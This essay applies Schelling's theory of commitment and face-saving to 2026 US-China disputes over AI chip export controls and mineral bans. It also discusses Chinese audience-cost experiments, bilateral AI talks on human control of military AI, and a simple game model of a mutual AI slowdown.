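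The threat still went further than China's reaction to an earlier American attempt to close chip "loopholes". The Commerce Ministry opposed that attempt in June and asked Washington to correct it, but did not threaten countermeasures, as Global Times reported in *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

### What Beijing did next

Beijing could have retaliated by letting its suspension of the mineral ban expire on 27 November. Instead, the Commerce Ministry announced on 24 November that it would extend the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users stayed in force, as Global Times noted in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

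By 3 December Beijing had announced no countermeasure to the chip rule. On 1 December the Commerce Ministry protested against an American advisory warning businesses about new Chinese laws and criticised export controls in general. Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026) reports no new threat or penalty. Two days later a journalist asked the foreign ministry about Huang's appearance at a closed hearing in Congress. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said she did not know the details and that China's position on American chip controls was consistent (Huang and Zhao, 2026, *Foreign Ministry: China's position on US chip export controls is consistent*).

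Beijing had acted faster in other disputes that year. In June the Pentagon added Chinese companies to its list of firms with alleged military links. Less than two weeks later China banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies and barred its government agencies from buying from 46 others. China Daily's *China slaps export controls on 10 US firms* (2026) quotes Liao Fan, a scholar at a state research institute, as saying the response would form a "deterrence mechanism" and make Washington think twice about further sanctions. This is Schelling's argument for protecting face, though it comes from a scholar rather than an official.

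On 5 August China retaliated again, five days after Washington added 43 Chinese companies to a list over alleged forced labour. The measures included tighter controls on drone parts and penalties for American organisations (Global Times, *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures*, 2026). Beijing therefore departed from its recent practice when it let 17 days pass after the chip rule without a countermeasure. If concern for its reputation made it retaliate in June and August, that concern should have applied in November too, especially after an explicit threat.

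### Why Beijing held back

Beijing may have kept its threat vague to protect its face, as a supporter of Schelling's theory could argue. But the theory would then account for both retaliation and restraint, so the events of November can't support it. The rival explanations make more definite predictions.

Mineral leverage gives Beijing a reason to wait. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, so a ban would hurt American manufacturers quickly. It would also push them to find other suppliers, which would weaken China's leverage. The first suspension lasted a year, but the extension lasts two months and ends three weeks before the American deadline for existing data centres. Beijing will have to decide about the minerals again before it knows the full effect of the chip rule. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that China was keeping the chip dispute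 separate from the truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further".

Zhao's remark also changes the threat's purpose. If Beijing now means to retaliate only against a further rule, it is trying to deter the next American step and is no longer trying to compel Washington to withdraw the November rule. It can then leave that rule unanswered without obviously breaking its word. Washington will learn how credible the new threat is only if it tightens the controls again.

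Washington had separated the disputes in much the same way. A week before the chip rule, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027. Chinese officials could see that Washington was tightening one set of controls while keeping its promise about another. Both governments also had a wider truce to lose, including tariff relief and a pause on further Chinese rare-earth controls. By calling the chip rule a breach of the presidents' consensus, the Commerce Ministry tied that truce to the dispute, much as players in Schelling's footnote attach a prize. This also gave Beijing more to lose if it retaliated.

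The divisions in Washington are another reason for restraint. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called Trump's support for Huang a "huge victory" for China because it showed that Trump believed in selling technology there whatever others wanted. The Straits Times found no evidence that Huang's return caused the extension, which Wilder thought Beijing had probably planned earlier. But Zhou, too, said that Beijing recognised the "different practices" of different American agencies. These divisions matter for face because Schelling usually wrote as though a country had a single reputation. If Chinese leaders think that Trump favours chip sales and his officials do not, they may learn from a change in American policy who won an argument in Washington, but little about how the United States will behave when threatened.

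Xi also wanted calm abroad before a Communist Party congress in 2027, where he was expected to secure a fourth term, and he was due to meet Trump again in Florida in December. The goal of self-sufficiency could have made restraint easier too, since Chinese chipmakers gain customers when Chinese companies can't rent Nvidia chips abroad. That gain is uncertain in the short run, because the companies that rented abroad presumably couldn't get good enough chips at home.

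The other two explanations concern the United States. A desire for revenue is consistent with Washington allowing sales of the H20 and H200, since it demanded a share of them, but not with a rule that puts sales in five more countries at risk. Concern about smuggling and rentals explains why the rule covers data centres and those five countries, whereas a government that only wanted to look tough could have chosen almost any target.

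### Did giving way invite more pressure?

The H20 reversal is the best candidate for a case in which backing down invited further pressure. Washington gave way in July 2025, and in October Beijing announced its most ambitious mineral controls so far. But Washington had issued the Affiliates Rule nine days before China published those controls. Beijing may have been retaliating against the new rule, exploiting what it had learned in July, or both. Even if the reversal did encourage Beijing, the lesson could have been that China's supply of magnets gave it leverage, not that Washington tended to back down. To show that reputation mattered, a historian would need evidence that Chinese officials cited the reversal as a sign of how Washington would respond to further pressure.

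The same goes for an apparent Chinese demand for further concessions. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Beijing wanted Washington to ease controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. But Chinese negotiators had raised the issue in earlier rounds of talks, so the demand may well have predated the H20 concession.

Other cases suggest the opposite. After China suspended its mineral controls in November 2025, Trump responded within weeks by approving the sale of a much better chip there. After China retaliated in June 2026, which supposedly made Washington think twice, the United States imposed several new restrictions in July. Six days after Beijing extended the mineral suspension in November 2026, Washington issued its business advisory, which warned American companies about Chinese law but placed no new limit on chips.

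## Do reputational stakes make de-escalation harder?

A leader who believes that a retreat will ruin his country's reputation may refuse to retreat, even if that belief is wrong. The evidence that yielding invites new challenges is mixed, but the officials whom Press and Mercer studied worried about their reputations anyway. Schelling explained how such worries can prolong a dispute and gave a good deal of advice on how to get out of one.

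### Why pressure can backfire

A government that obeys a deterrent threat only has to do nothing, and it can claim that it never meant to act. Chinese leaders never had to admit that American threats kept them away from Quemoy. As Schelling noted in *The Art of Commitment*, they went on saying that they would take the island in their own good time. Compellence, which demands that a government do something, removes this excuse. When the Soviets pulled their missiles out of Cuba in 1962, they couldn't claim that they had been about to do so anyway.

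At Quemoy, each increase in Chinese pressure made Washington more determined to stay, because Dulles would not leave under duress. Schelling thought almost everyone in America, surely including the president, would have been relieved if an earthquake had sunk the island.

Schelling concluded that a compellent threat works only if the target would lose no more by complying, in prestige and self-respect as well as substance, than it would from the threatened punishment. Suppose a government would lose 3 units by withdrawing a rule, 1 more by looking submissive, and 5 if punished for refusing. It should withdraw the rule, because it would lose 4 instead of 5. If its adversary then makes the threat harsher and more public, the loss from punishment might rise to 6 and the loss from looking submissive to 4. The government would now lose 7 by complying, so it refuses, even though the punishment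 is worse than the one that would have made it comply before.

Beijing would make compliance easier for Washington by aiming its threat at the next chip rule, as Zhao suggested it was doing. If Washington had withdrawn its November rule a week after Beijing threatened countermeasures, everyone would have concluded that it had given in to the threat. Nobody outside the US government will know whether the threat had any effect if Washington never issues another rule.

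Schelling observed that someone who declines an invitation to play chicken has already played, because onlookers treat the refusal as a swerve. A government that ignores a public ultimatum can therefore lose face, even if it finds the quarrel silly.

As Schelling warned, repeated small concessions make a later firm line hard to believe, and American chip policy gives Chinese officials some reason for doubt. Within months of Lutnick's remark about third-best chips, Trump agreed to sell China the H200. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) calls the H200 Nvidia's "second tier" chip and reports Bessent's assurance that Trump had taken a "very firm line" against selling anything better. Chinese officials who remember the earlier line may wonder how long this one will last. But Nvidia keeps releasing faster chips, so even a consistent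 policy of selling China chips a fixed distance behind the best would mean selling it better chips over time. Washington could make its line more believable by specifying how far behind the best those chips must be.

### Domestic audiences

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down. Yue's *Harnessing the Masses* (2021) traces the theory to the political scientist James Fearon's 1994 work, which built on Schelling. The risk of this damage makes a public threat a kind of commitment, and if both leaders have made one, both will find it harder to de-escalate. Voters punish the leader in a democracy, while other members of the elite may do so in an autocracy. A fall in approval after a retreat does not by itself prove an audience cost, since citizens may dislike the retreat because they care about the issue in dispute.

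Researchers have looked for such effects in China with survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups read different versions of a story. For *Can China Back Down?* (2017), Quek and Johnston ran an experiment in 2015 about a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan. They compared approval of a Chinese leader who made concessions in various ways with a baseline level of support for conceding. Approval rose above the baseline if the leader promised economic sanctions instead of force, invoked China's peaceful identity, cited the cost of conflict to China's development, or accepted United Nations mediation. It fell below the baseline if he backed down under American military threats, especially among nationalists and hawks.

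This is the Quemoy problem with the sides reversed. Quek and Johnston conclude that if public opinion constrains Chinese leaders, an American attempt to force them to back down could constrain them even more.

*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes, one using a hypothetical scenario and the other reminding respondents of selected recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had first explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of vague threats that it didn't carry out. Approval also rose when the government justified restraint by pointing to future success, or stressed the injustices China had suffered from foreign powers.

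Neither study covered AI. If their findings on island disputes also apply to disputes over chips, Beijing's promise of unspecified "necessary measures" in November may not have hurt its standing at home, and perhaps improved it somewhat.

Yue's own experiment comes closer to the chip disputes because it concerned the trade war that began in 2018. He surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese citizens in August 2018 and January 2019 and gave them different hypothetical outcomes of the bargaining with Washington. Respondents approved more of standing firm when they thought it improved China's reputation for resolve, and less when they noticed the economic losses. In August, the effect of economic losses was at most a fifth as large as the effect of reputation. By January, after the trade war had fully escalated, it was about half as large. Among respondents with a warmer view of the United States, the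 two effects were nearly equal by then.

The exact ratios depend on the strong assumption that nothing else influenced both respondents' beliefs about reputation or losses and their approval. The change over time is more convincing, because Yue found a similar shift in over 500,000 posts on the social network Weibo. As the conflict escalated, users moved from discussing China's resolute stance to discussing economic problems and the chances of a settlement.

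A visible foreign threat can make a concession harder for the Chinese public to accept, while mounting economic losses can make it easier. American officials who want a concession from Beijing would therefore do better to leave the economic pressure in place and say little about it.

The Chinese public also seems to distinguish a bargain from a surrender. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) reports that researchers surveyed 2,506 mainland adults between late October 2025 and early January 2026 and described the public as "ready to deal but not back down". Such a public could accept an outcome like the Busan truce, in which both sides made concessions.

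It isn't clear how much reputational stakes constrain Chinese leaders. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *When and How China De-escalates in Crises* finds that none of China's foreign policy crises since its 1988 clash with Vietnam has become a war, and that Beijing has tended to back off when it met strong resistance. If public opinion had kept Chinese leaders from backing down, we would expect some of those crises to have escalated further. The leaders may have accepted some disapproval to avoid war, or retreated in ways that most citizens barely noticed. Retreating quietly should be easier in a dispute over chips, since few people follow export thresholds.

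Trump has his own domestic audience. Members of Congress who praised the chip rule for showing that America was serious would presumably say that withdrawing it showed America was not.

### Schelling's ways out

Schelling warned that a government loses credibility elsewhere if it simply declares that a commitment no longer holds. Dulles could not simply have announced in 1958 that nobody cared about Quemoy and that the American defence line would be neater without it. If a declaration were enough to cancel a commitment, Schelling argued, the commitment would have been worthless in the first place. A government that wants to retreat with little loss of credibility therefore needs to give observers another explanation for what it is doing.

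An outside event can give a state a reason to back down without losing face. Schelling's example was the American naval base at Guantanamo after Fidel Castro's government turned off its water. Leaving then would have been a conspicuous act of submission. If a change in the weather had dried up the supply and made the base too expensive to run, the Americans might have left without seeming to give in to Castro.

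A rule can serve the same purpose, because someone who declines a dare by citing a rule against it doesn't look timid. United Nations mediation may have raised approval in Quek and Johnston's experiment for a similar reason. If Washington wants to soften the November chip rule, the public comment period gives it an excuse. BIS could narrow the rule after American companies complain and say, truthfully, that it listened to them.

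Simultaneous concessions help because neither side has to go first. After the Cuban crisis the United States removed its own missiles from Turkey, and Schelling noted a widespread suspicion, which was correct, that this was part of a bargain. The president's brother, Robert Kennedy, had privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles would go if Moscow kept quiet about it. Secrecy let Washington make the concession with little damage to its reputation, but it also led many Americans to conclude, wrongly, that firmness alone had resolved the crisis.

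Schelling saw another use for privacy and vagueness in Vietnam. The press criticised President Johnson in 1965 for bombing North Vietnam without making his aims entirely clear. Schelling replied that if any European journalist could tell exactly what Johnson demanded, any compliance by North Vietnam would be public and perhaps quite embarrassing. This is hard to reconcile with his advice that a compellent demand should be definite. Making a precise demand in private avoids most of the conflict between these two positions, since the target knows what to do and onlookers can't tell that it has complied.

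The vagueness of Beijing's November demand over chips made it weak, but it also left Beijing free to accept a small gesture as enough.

Schelling's advice to help an adversary retreat is hard to follow because a state can benefit from its adversary's embarrassment. After 1958 Beijing kept up enough military pressure on Quemoy to make any American withdrawal look like a retreat under duress, and Schelling suspected that Chinese leaders enjoyed Washington's discomfort. *Untying Hands* (Quek 2021) points out that there is far more research on how states tie their own hands than on how an opponent might untie them.

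Careful wording can help a government loosen a half-made commitment. When Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba, he presented it as a confrontation with Moscow. The Soviet reply the next day accused the United States of piracy and of dictating to Cuba, but did not directly address Kennedy's demand that the missiles leave. Schelling thought the Soviets had avoided deepening their commitment to Cuba by treating the affair as a Caribbean one.

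### The AI talks of 2026

Schelling also saw that two adversaries can back away from a shared danger without either appearing to yield to the other. AI suits this approach because both governments have reason to fear accidents and loss of control. Xi's visit to Washington in September launched a bilateral dialogue on AI, though ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the visit left the countries' technology competition unresolved. Trump and Xi also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

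The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, two days after the Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over chips. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent went further and said they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI.

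In an interview quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent described this understanding in three ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The broadest version would forbid a drone from choosing and attacking a single vehicle on its own, but the narrower ones might allow it. The name of the technology is also imprecise, since the White House said that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence".

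Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the understanding. By contrast, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included this in its written account of the meeting.

The loose wording probably made agreement easier, since neither leader had to name a weapon he would give up. But neither government had publicly asked for the right to let machines start major military operations, so there may have been little to disagree about. The understanding hardly binds either government, because without an agreed text each could dispute any accusation that it had broken its word. Neither has therefore staked much of its reputation on keeping to it.

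The incident channel will be easier to judge, because officials will either use it or not. Having a channel doesn't guarantee that both sides will use it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government may also hesitate to report an AI accident for fear of looking incompetent. If both governments had to report certain kinds of incident, a report would show only that the government was following the rule.

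The talks show that the chip dispute had not made cooperation on AI impossible. Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the military understanding. Schelling thought the Cuban crisis had stayed contained partly because both sides treated it as a Caribbean dispute and did not extend it to Berlin. Washington and Beijing seem to have kept chips and AI safety separate in a similar way so far.

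### Could both countries slow down?

Some people want the US and Chinese governments to slow or stop the development of the most powerful AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for an international halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which could hardly work without both countries. Fear of looking weak might keep the two governments from agreeing, but so might the difficulty of checking whether the other side has really slowed and the advantage of being ahead.

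An invented example helps separate these obstacles. Each country can slow down or race. Each gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. A country that slows down while the other races gets 0. The most important payoff is the one for racing while the other slows down.

Suppose that a lead in AI is worth 4, because it brings great military and economic power. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does. Concern for face plays no part in this choice, so face-saving devices will not help.

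Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because a country that builds dangerous AI endangers itself too. If a country thinks the other will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 3*p* to it and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. It should slow down if *p* is above one half. Inspections to verify compliance could help by making each government more confident that the other will slow down.

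Fear of looking weak adds a penalty, *c*, to slowing down. The country should then slow down only if *p*, the probability that the other will too, is above (1 + *c*)/2. If *c* is 0.4, it needs to be 70% confident rather than 50%. If *c* is 1 or more, even certainty isn't enough. A joint announcement, or an explanation both countries could give, such as a serious AI accident, could bring *c* close to zero, but it wouldn't help inspectors find a hidden data centre.

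The advantage of being ahead looks like the largest obstacle to de-escalation at present. Bessent said in an interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also thought China was probably many years behind in chips. A freeze that preserved that gap would not appeal to Beijing, even if an American president proposed it politely and in private.

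Verifying an agreement to limit computing power would also be difficult, because inspectors would have to find smuggled chips and work out who was using rented ones, and for what.

Negotiators could find out how much face matters by making the same offer in different ways. If Beijing rejected a public American call for a slowdown but accepted identical terms offered privately and announced jointly, fear of looking weak would probably explain the first refusal. If it rejected both offers, the obstacle would more likely be the terms themselves or doubt that Washington would keep them.
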